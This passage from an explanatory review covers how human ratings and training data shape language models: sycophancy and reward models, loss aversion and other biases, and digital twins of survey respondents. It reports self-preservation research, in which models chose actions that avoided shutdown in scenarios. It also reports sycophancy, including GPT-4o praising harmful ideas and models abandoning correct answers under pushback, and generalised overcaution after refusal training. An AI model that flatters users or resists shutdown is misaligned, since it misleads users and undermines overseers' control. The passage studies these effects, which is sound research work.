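Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement against truth directly, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters could not look anything up, and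 the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary answers mislead raters.

Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two kinds of sycophancy less common, but using it for reinforcement learning made some kinds more common.

Newer data suggest that how much raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* graded how strongly answers agreed with the user in three datasets. Excluding ties, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

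The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. The paper adds that even sound ratings could teach sycophancy. If users in a dataset are mostly right, raters will mostly have good reason to reward agreement, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

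Live ratings from users have also caused problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after its release because the chatbot praised even harmful ideas (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The company acknowledged that it had relied too much on users' momentary likes and dislikes. A Stanford experiment with 2,405 people, described by Lee (2026) in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, helps explain why such ratings are a poor guide. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted the chatbot more and wanted to use it again.

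### How much of sycophancy comes from ratings

Sycophancy has sources besides raters, and raters may not be the main one. Yang and colleagues found that open models were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. They also measured how strongly each training dataset produced a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the four datasets that produced it most strongly consisted of example answers for fine-tuning, not preference data. One model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, which used no ratings of agreeableness.

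Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviors with different origins. They gave 13 versions of five model families multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already shifted toward the claimed answer, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly preserved this ranking.

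The other behavior is giving in when the user questions an answer. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave them up more often than its pretrained base did. The increase began with fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training then made the problem worse in one model family and better in another.

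These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models gave in to pushback more often than the finished ones. But Yang's simulated users gave four rounds of increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, while Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument. A pretrained model may resist simple disapproval but give in to something that looks like evidence.

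Amplification can therefore happen, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that it sometimes does. It doesn't follow that raters taught today's models most of their sycophancy. There is also less evidence about the largest commercial models, because these comparisons require access to every stage of training.

### How current chatbots score

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) pressed 17 models to change their positions on a range of topics. Gemini-3-Flash reversed itself on 5.3% of topics and the much older Mistral-7B on 55.7%. More capable models generally did better. But Губайловский reports a Stanford study that retested 50 known quirks on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared from the newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown.

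The results depend heavily on the test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated ten models' responses to people describing conflicts, and found Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. Holding to a position is a different skill from refusing to flatter someone after a quarrel, and results may also vary between versions of Gemini.

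Sycophancy also varies by topic. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Questions on such topics rarely have an agreed answer that users or raters could check a response against.

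### Length, confidence and familiar words

The same mechanism applies to any feature that raters slightly favor, most clearly length. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that raters' preferences had brought. Longer answers are often more complete, but the preference for them becomes a flaw when it leads a chatbot to pad an answer that was already complete.

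Confidence is more troubling because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive answers sounded and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Yao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though they measured models' probabilities, not their tone. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four tests changed by only a few points. But part of this increase came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any ratings were used.

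People also tend to prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators favored more typical text even when two answers were equally correct. In the earlier formula, this preference adds to the reward for wording that was already probable, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. The most likely phrasing becomes even more likely, and the chatbot's answers become more alike. Here training amplifies the habits of everyone who wrote the pretraining text, and the raters only select among those habits.

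Words such as "delve" became far more common in some kinds of writing after ChatGPT appeared. In 2024 the *Guardian* suggested that "delve" might have come from annotators in African countries, since it is common in Nigerian business English. If so, raters passed on a regional habit by rewarding wording familiar to them.

Fairly good evidence supports the idea that ratings can make particular words more common. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after training on human feedback to find words that the later version overused. They then asked people to choose between versions of a text, and the participants tended to prefer those containing such words.

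The link to raters from a particular country is much weaker. A word can be common both in Nigeria and in a chatbot's answers without Nigerian raters being the cause, since readers elsewhere may reward it because it sounds educated. The model might also have copied the word from example answers written by annotators, rather than learned that raters prefer it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change only the raters' country and count how often the model uses such words. Even then, the result might not apply to newer models, which can pick up vocabulary from other chatbots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers for Tülu 3, an open model, and judged some of its preference data.

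### Tired and distressed raters

Goldberg thought of a clinician's fatigue as a source of random error, which averaging removes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers what would happen if working conditions changed many raters' preferences in the same direction. Its main hypothesis is that people under sustained strain prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that chatbots learn to give such answers to distressed users.

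If strained raters supply a fraction f of the ratings, and strain raises their preference for the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference becomes

p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the preference without strain. In the paper's example, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, which moves an even choice to 53% and creates a reward gap of 0.12. With β equal to 10, that gap would more than triple the odds of the comforting answer.

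These numbers are illustrative. The paper collected no ratings and did not measure fatigue or distress. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and it cites little direct evidence about people who rate chatbot answers.

The paper proposes looking for the predicted pattern in finished models by giving each one 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measuring how soon and how strongly its answers validate the user. A pilot on three stages of Tülu 3 would check whether these measurements are reliable. It could not show that raters' distress caused the pattern, since a company might have chosen a warm style. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to different working conditions and have them judge the same pairs of answers.

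### Why more raters don't help

Hiring more raters makes the estimate of their average preference more precise, but it doesn't reduce the bias in that preference. If people choose agreement 55% of the time, an estimate from 100 choices will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 choices by about half a point.

Taking a majority vote on each pair can make the bias worse. The figures in the table are for raters who choose independently, with the same percentage applying to every pair.

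| Raters voting on each pair | Each picks agreement 45% of the time | Each picks agreement 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |

In the right-hand column, a reward model trained on the majority votes of 101 raters would learn a gap of about 1.7 in favor of agreement, instead of the 0.20 it would learn from individual raters. Pooling votes makes the result worse here, whereas it improved the result among weak chess players. Sharma and colleagues could still reasonably suggest pooling more raters' judgments, because their raters usually preferred the truth.

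*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because choosing the better of two answers inevitably mixes quality with agreement. But Community Alignment's annotators also chose between answers, and they did not reward agreement with mistaken moral claims, which is evidence that this mixing is not inevitable. Although adding more of the same raters cannot eliminate sycophancy, changing who rates and what they are asked to consider may do so.

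### What does help

One possible change is to have someone other than the asker rate the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they share the misconception in the question. Chatbot Arena's results fit this conjecture, but its voters differ from Community Alignment's annotators in many other ways. Raters who can check facts should also do better than Sharma and colleagues' raters, who had to judge persuasive errors without help.

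Developers can also correct the reward after collecting the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that would stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example with a 55% preference, the penalty equals the gap of 0.20, and the chatbot would still agree with false claims 20% of the time, as it did at the start. The paper did not test this penalty, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar one. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood, which is hardest to find for the personal questions where Claude was most sycophantic.

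A simpler correction is to change the reward model's prompt. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic, but still far from those a perfect judge of truth would choose.

None of these measures removes sycophancy that a model learned before preference training, so developers would also need to examine their example answers. They would also need to avoid overcorrecting. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models with a simulated user who pressed them over several messages, and scored yielding to the user separately from acknowledging the user's feelings. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and when instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive.

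## Loss aversion and other human biases in language models

Chatbots can learn to flatter the people who rate their answers. It is harder to test whether models also pick up people's fears, because nobody can measure fear in a language model directly, so researchers measure how strongly a model avoids losses, risks or threats. The best-studied form of this avoidance in language models is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

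The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how heavily a person weighs losses relative to gains. A λ of 1 means that they count equally. Take a coin toss that pays $6 for tails and costs $5 for heads. It earns 50 cents on average, so a person with a λ of 1 accepts it. A person with a λ of 2 gives the $5 loss as much weight as a $10 gain and turns the bet down. In general, a person accepts a 50-50 bet with gain G and loss L if G is greater than λL.

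Researchers disagree about how loss averse people are. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites three reviews of human experiments, which put the average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest figure comes from the same data as the highest, but includes only bets that had gains and losses of equal size and were presented in no particular order. If 1.07 is right, most people have little loss aversion for models to inherit.

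Loss aversion isn't always a flaw. Turning down the coin toss is sensible for someone who needs the $5 to get home. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often succeed, and that whether to remove one from a model should depend on how well the shortcut works in practice.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In their cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, is a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each of the four combinations of model and data with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

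To score a bias, the researchers compared a model's answers to two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the neutral version asks a manager what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For 30 of the 32 biases, the score is

k·(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

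where a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ the answer to the other. The constant k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean a shift in the direction typical of people. A model that answers 50% without the number and 70% with it scores 20/70, or 0.29.

The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores measures how much their biases differ. Models with the same pretrained base were 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. Models with the same fine-tuning data were only 4% closer than models with different data, and random groupings gave a difference of about 1%. The silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly distinct and about 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by data. The base mattered more, but both scores are low, so neither grouping separated the models cleanly. Six models that other groups had built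 from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

Not every individual bias followed this pattern. The table shows average scores for loss aversion and for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias and base model | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, OLMo | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Loss aversion, T5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Belief bias, OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
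| Belief bias, T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Belief bias depended on the base model, but loss aversion seems to have depended on the fine-tuning data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher for loss aversion than all six trained on Flan. This evidence is only suggestive, because among 32 unrelated biases, chance alone would separate the two groups this completely on at least one about 7% of the time. Also, the version of OLMo that its own developers fine-tuned scored −0.02, which doesn't fit the pattern.

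Chance during training strongly affected some scores. Three training runs of OLMo on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news extra weight. A swap test therefore needs repeated runs.

A small group of answer writers would probably have even less influence than these datasets did, because two groups following the same instructions should differ less than Tulu-2 and Flan do. But Itzhak and colleagues did not measure the biases of the people behind either dataset, so they couldn't check whether any bias passed from writer to model. They also used small models and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and did not study preference training.

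Pretraining may produce only a weak form of a bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked in models' internal activity for patterns linked to being swayed by cues, such as an answer suggested by the user. The patterns were faint in pretrained models, and later training made them three to five times stronger.

Both datasets in the cross-tuning experiment are for training a model to follow instructions in general. Training only on examples of risky choices can have a more specific effect. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that training models on choices suited to particular personas (descriptions of people) moved the models' estimated attitudes to risk and loss closer to those of the personas.

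### Telling a model how people behaved

Yechiam and Tarabeih described people's behavior in the prompt, without changing the models' training. They then asked GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Qwen2.5-72B to make their own choices, running each model 100 separate times per condition.

Their first study described two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of 1:1, and added that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the runs took it if it was in the currency people preferred but not otherwise. When it was only 5, 17.0% did so.

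In the second study, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Almost anyone would choose 12 units of money over 11 when each unit is worth the same, so this choice is not evidence that people like Tenits better. The models still favored the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as before. GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred that currency.

The third study tested loss aversion with coin tosses that paid $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Some prompts described an invented experiment in which most people rejected the bet with a $5 loss. Others described one in which people mostly accepted even a $6 loss. The prompts gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or 43. To estimate λ for each run, the researchers divided $6 by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest it accepted, then averaged the two results. If the model accepted a $4 loss but rejected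 a $5 loss, λ would be 1.35.

| People in the prompt | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The size of the sample made almost no difference. In the loss-averse version, 60% of participants rejected the bet with the $5 loss. Out of 43 people that is about 26, which could easily happen by chance if people in general were evenly split. Out of 10,583 it could not. (Even the larger sample is no reason to refuse a bet that makes money on average.)

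In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of the three reviews of human loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after the paper that reported 1.96, and 1.04 after the paper that reported 1.07. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 after the one that reported 1.96 and 1.08 after the one that reported 1.07. GPT-4o copied the weight people give to losses even though the paper that reported 1.96 calls that weight disproportionate.

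However, the prompt in this study told the models to answer using only the information provided, which they may have taken as a request to answer as the participants would. The third study is better evidence of copying because its prompts only described the experiment and asked for a decision. Copying also has limits. When GPT-4o judged all the bets together, the description affected its choices only where the gain equaled the loss, so copying did not lower its expected winnings.

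All four studies measured the effect of prompts and left the models' weights unchanged. A report that sways a model when it fills the prompt might not do so when it is one document among billions in pretraining.

### How biased recent models are

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected 2.8 million answers. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Larger models tended to be less biased, and more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases.

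Not every answer that the survey counted is clearly a bias. Its example for loss aversion offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The survey classes the sure coins as the biased choice. But someone with a λ of 2 would value the gamble at

(0.8 × 200) − 2 × (0.2 × 50) = 140 coins

and should still take it. Loss aversion alone would explain refusing only if λ were above 6. A model that takes the sure coins is more likely to be showing an ordinary dislike of risk.

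Studies that estimate λ directly find little loss aversion in newer models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, choices between gambles and sure amounts. The models' λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. According to *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), loss aversion was high in GPT-3.5 and had disappeared or reversed by GPT-4.1.

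Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to 50. In the human experiment they followed, people rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses when they saw one outcome at a time. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains about 50 and large losses about −26. A pretrained version of Llama also rated gains more strongly, which is preliminary evidence that the imbalance begins before any annotator is involved. The imbalance largely disappeared when two of the models rated all the outcomes together, and it did not carry over to choices. A model's statements about how a loss would feel are therefore a poor guide to whether it will avoid one.

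A model can also be biased in the opposite direction from people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later on six biases. Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Describing the same options as gains or as losses (framing) still changed the models' answers, but reliably in the opposite direction from people's. Loss aversion was reversed in all seven models, with an average score of −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average rests on only five questions whose results varied widely, so the true figure could be zero.

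Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the six biases Kraishan studied. It seems to help more when a question states the odds and payoffs. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent and closer to those with the best average payoff. The small Qwen3 model they studied most closely showed little loss aversion when it reasoned.

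In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic psychology questions. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about facts and probabilities, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, while Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback was partly responsible, but they did not test this.

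### Why feedback from people can make a model less human

Later evidence counts against the idea that human feedback generally makes models behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability different models gave to each response. Pretrained models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small but larger in newer models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

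One possible reason is that finished models give more predictable answers, while people vary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the finished models were also worse at picking the response that a person gave. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts that a model had learned from text. (Digital twins also tend to be more rational than the people they copy.)

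Ratings can have a similar effect because people may prefer a chatbot to give answers they would never give themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on preferences can make a model less human-like even when people supply all the preferences and answers. The earlier formula for training against a reward helps explain why: if a model's starting probabilities match how often people give each answer, they will continue to match only if every answer earns the same reward. In the paper's experiments, models moved further from people's own answers as the weight on preferences increased, whether the training favored the preferred answers or the rejected ones.

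Training a model to predict people's choices has the opposite effect. Binz and colleagues also evaluated Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions of people's behavior by 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments unlike those it had trained on. A model is therefore more likely to pick up people's loss aversion by copying their choices than by learning from their ratings of its answers.

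### Aversion to risk and to being shut down

When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to feel fear, it refused every gamble, however good the odds. It had evidently learned how frightened people behave, although it did not behave that way by default.

Training can make a model cautious by default, even when the examples are not meant to teach caution. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, including a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. When asked about its attitude as an investor, the model usually answered that it was risk-neutral before this training, and that it was risk-averse 98% of the time afterward. It also invested less in a simulated choice after the training.

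This doesn't show that the model copied anyone's fear, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how the people who wrote the examples felt about risk. The model may instead have generalized from refusing dangerous requests to avoiding risk of any kind, even if the writers were not that cautious themselves.

In *Visceral Machines* (2018), researchers tried to pass human fear on to a driving program. They recorded the pulse of experienced drivers in a realistic simulator and trained a neural network to predict signs of stress from what was happening on the road. The program then learned from two combined rewards, one for driving tasks such as keeping up speed and one for staying in situations that the network predicted would be calm. A program trained this way should also inherit needless fears. If harmless tunnels made the drivers tense, it would earn less reward for driving through them.

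Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch with and without human writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction about evil machines. Filtering out this text removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI to preserve itself, gain resources or avoid being shut down, for example. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another, compared with 31% and 22% for the filtered model.

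Human writing about AI therefore made these choices more common. But random guessing would produce them 50% of the time, so even the unfiltered model did not favor self-preservation. Tice and colleagues also don't report a separate score for avoiding shutdown. The models were fairly small, and they only picked answers and didn't have to act on them.

These models seem to have learned what people expect an AI to do. They probably did not inherit the writers' own fear of death, which appears in plenty of text that the filter left in place. Adding text with different expectations had a larger effect than removing text with the existing ones. When Tice and colleagues kept all the human text and added AI-written documents about systems that behave well under pressure, the rates fell to 9% and 6%. The difference persisted after further training to make the models safe and helpful. After this training,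 and with a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on the extra documents chose the undesirable action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained only on the human text.

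## Digital twins of survey respondents

The tests of loss aversion mostly measured how a model behaves when it isn't asked to imitate a particular person. Market researchers and social scientists often want a digital twin, a copy of one individual that they can question instead of the person. A faithful twin has to repeat the person's mistakes as well as their opinions. Digital twins capture some of the differences between people, but they often give more sensible answers than the people they copy.

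### How researchers build a twin

Most twins are an ordinary language model with a very long prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. To question someone's twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. A 2026 revision of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tests twins given the person's survey answers.

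In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used only written questions. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about their personality, politics, spending and reasoning. Each twin's prompt lists the questions and the person's answers, except those the researchers hold back to test the twin. Both research teams also asked the same people some questions again, because nobody can expect a twin to match a person's answers more closely than the person does when asked a second time.

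### Three ways to score a twin

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answers come to the person's. For a question with a numerical scale,

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (range of the scale)

For questions with separate options, it is the share of exact matches.

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. In Toubia and colleagues' first test, the twins were 71.7% accurate, and people's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy, which gives a ratio of 88%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing was 59.2% accurate, which gives a ratio of 72%.

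The third measure is the correlation across people. It shows whether people who give higher answers to a single question also have twins that give higher answers to it.

Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and we build two sets of twins.

| | Answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four people | 3, 4, 4, 5 | | |
| Twins that all give the same answer | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 92% | 0 |
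| Twins that are each one point too high | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 83% | 1 |

The identical twins are more accurate, although they contain no information about how the four people differ. Their correlation is undefined, but researchers may count it as 0. The other twins get every answer wrong but rank the four people in the correct order.

A correlation can also hide a loss of individuality if researchers calculate it within each person instead of across people. For five personality traits, the interview twins' scores correlated with those of the people they imitated at 0.83 within each person, but only 0.56 across people. A twin can achieve a high within-person correlation by reflecting which traits people in general rate higher. Even twins that received only demographic facts reached 0.73 on this measure.

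### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of twins built from survey answers. *Science Advances* published a version in 2026. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 studies and registered their plans in advance. They then recruited 1,784 of the people whose survey answers Toubia and colleagues had used to build twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Each person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

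| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The full twins were 11.9 percentage points more accurate than random answers, but the model gained 10.5 of those points without any information about the person. The difference between the full twins and those with only demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance. The 500 answers helped more with ranking people than with accuracy, but the correlation was still only 0.20, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

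Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the highest correlation they reached was 0.23. Much of the problem seems to be that the 500 answers contain too little information. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program on the same data plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was about the same as the program's after it had learned from 180 people, so twins could be useful when nobody has run the survey yet.

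Park and colleagues report better results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. Twins that received both the interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's answers. Twins with only demographic facts matched 60.4%, and people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. Part of the difference from the mega-study probably comes from the questions. The interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in another four. The mega-study mostly asked how people would react to something new. (Three of the paper's authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.)

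### How twins differ from their originals

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The most general is that twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from its human counterpart's by 0.25 on average, but by only 0.18 from the answer the model gave when given no personal information.

The researchers suggest that a twin starts from the model's usual answer and moves too little toward the person. As a simple formula,

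twin's answer = (1 − w)·b + w·p

where b is the model's usual answer, p is the person's answer and w is the weight on the person. Let b be 6 and w be 0.3. People who answer 1 and 4 then have twins that answer 4.5 and 5.4. A gap of three points shrinks to 0.9, and both twins lean toward the model's opinion. But this can't be the whole explanation, because twins that followed the formula would still rank people perfectly. A correlation of 0.20 shows that the model also often misjudges how a person differs from its usual answer.

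Twins can also be too consistent. When Park and colleagues surveyed the Claude interview twins twice, the twins repeated 96% of their answers, while people repeated 80%. So these twins lacked most of the random error in their originals' answers, as Goldberg's equations did. Consistency depends on the model, since twins that ran on the older GPT-4o repeated only 79%.

Stereotyping is the second distortion. The mega-study's twins were closer to twins given only demographic facts (0.13) than to the people themselves. Some of this is unavoidable, because people's answers include random error that no twin can predict. But Park and colleagues' best twins did better, agreeing with their own person on 73% of answers and with a demographic twin on 69%.

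The mega-study's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The model accounts for only part of this difference, since some people are harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' study, the best twins' accuracy differed by 2.7 points between education levels, while people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points.

The fourth distortion is that twins' answers lean toward certain views more than the answers of the people they copy. In the mega-study, twins were more likely than those people to answer that others are fair and can be trusted. Their answers were also more favorable to hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas that came from humans. Toubia and colleagues found that 45% of people supported more deportations of immigrants living in the United States illegally,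 compared with 26% of their twins.

A more detailed description doesn't necessarily correct such leanings. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia, reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated answers more progressive. But Park and colleagues' best twins showed almost no partisan lean, so the problem varies with the model, the questions or the kind of description.

### Twins without their originals' mistakes

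Peng and colleagues call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality. Twins tend to know more than the people they copy and to fall for fewer of the traps in psychology experiments.

In one of Toubia and colleagues' tests of anchoring, people saw a high or a low number and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number swayed their estimates, and only about 10% gave the correct answer, 54. Among the twins, 98.8% answered 54, so the number could hardly affect their estimates. The model had plenty of evidence that people make mistakes, because its prompts included each person's answers to 85 questions testing knowledge and reasoning.

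In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated these tests with the same people's data and six other models. The table compares the results on three questions.

| | People | Toubia and colleagues' twins | Zhang and Ma's twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the number of African countries | 10% | 99% | 93% to nearly 100% (three models) |
| Refused the vaccine | 45% | 4% | 0.2% to 9% (five models) |
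| Always bet on the likelier outcome | 30% | 100% | 100% (all models) |

The vaccine in the second question carries a 5% risk of death but protects against a flu with a 10% risk. Refusing it is a standard sign of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. The third question tests whether people match their bets to the odds. If 70% of the cards in a deck are red, always betting on red wins 70% of the time, while betting on red 70% of the time wins only 58%.

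The twins' answers to the vaccine question may have more to do with trust than with rationality. Toubia and colleagues note that all their twins also approved of a surgeon's decision to operate, whether the patient lived or died, while about a fifth of people did not. They suggest that the twins may trust doctors more than people do.

Twins kept some human biases. Toubia and colleagues' twins reproduced about half of the 16 classic effects, including reacting to whether a question described its options as gains or losses and overestimating how many people shared their opinions. In Zhang and Ma's study, the number of effects reproduced ranged from 5 to 11, depending on the model. The people and their answers were the same each time, so whether a twin has a bias can depend more on the model that runs it than on the person it represents.

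The mega-study found the same tendency on new material. Twins were almost always right on questions with a correct answer. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes the original more popular. Yet twins ranked people better than usual on questions about cognitive skills, so they may preserve some information about who is more likely to make a mistake, even though they make too few mistakes overall.

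Evidence from economic games is weaker than it first appears. Park and colleagues measured how much closer twins came than people to the choices that would earn the most money. The excess was 0.042 for twins with demographic facts and 0.043 for twins with interviews and surveys, so the extra information didn't help at all. (People's own choices shifted by 0.013 when they played again.)

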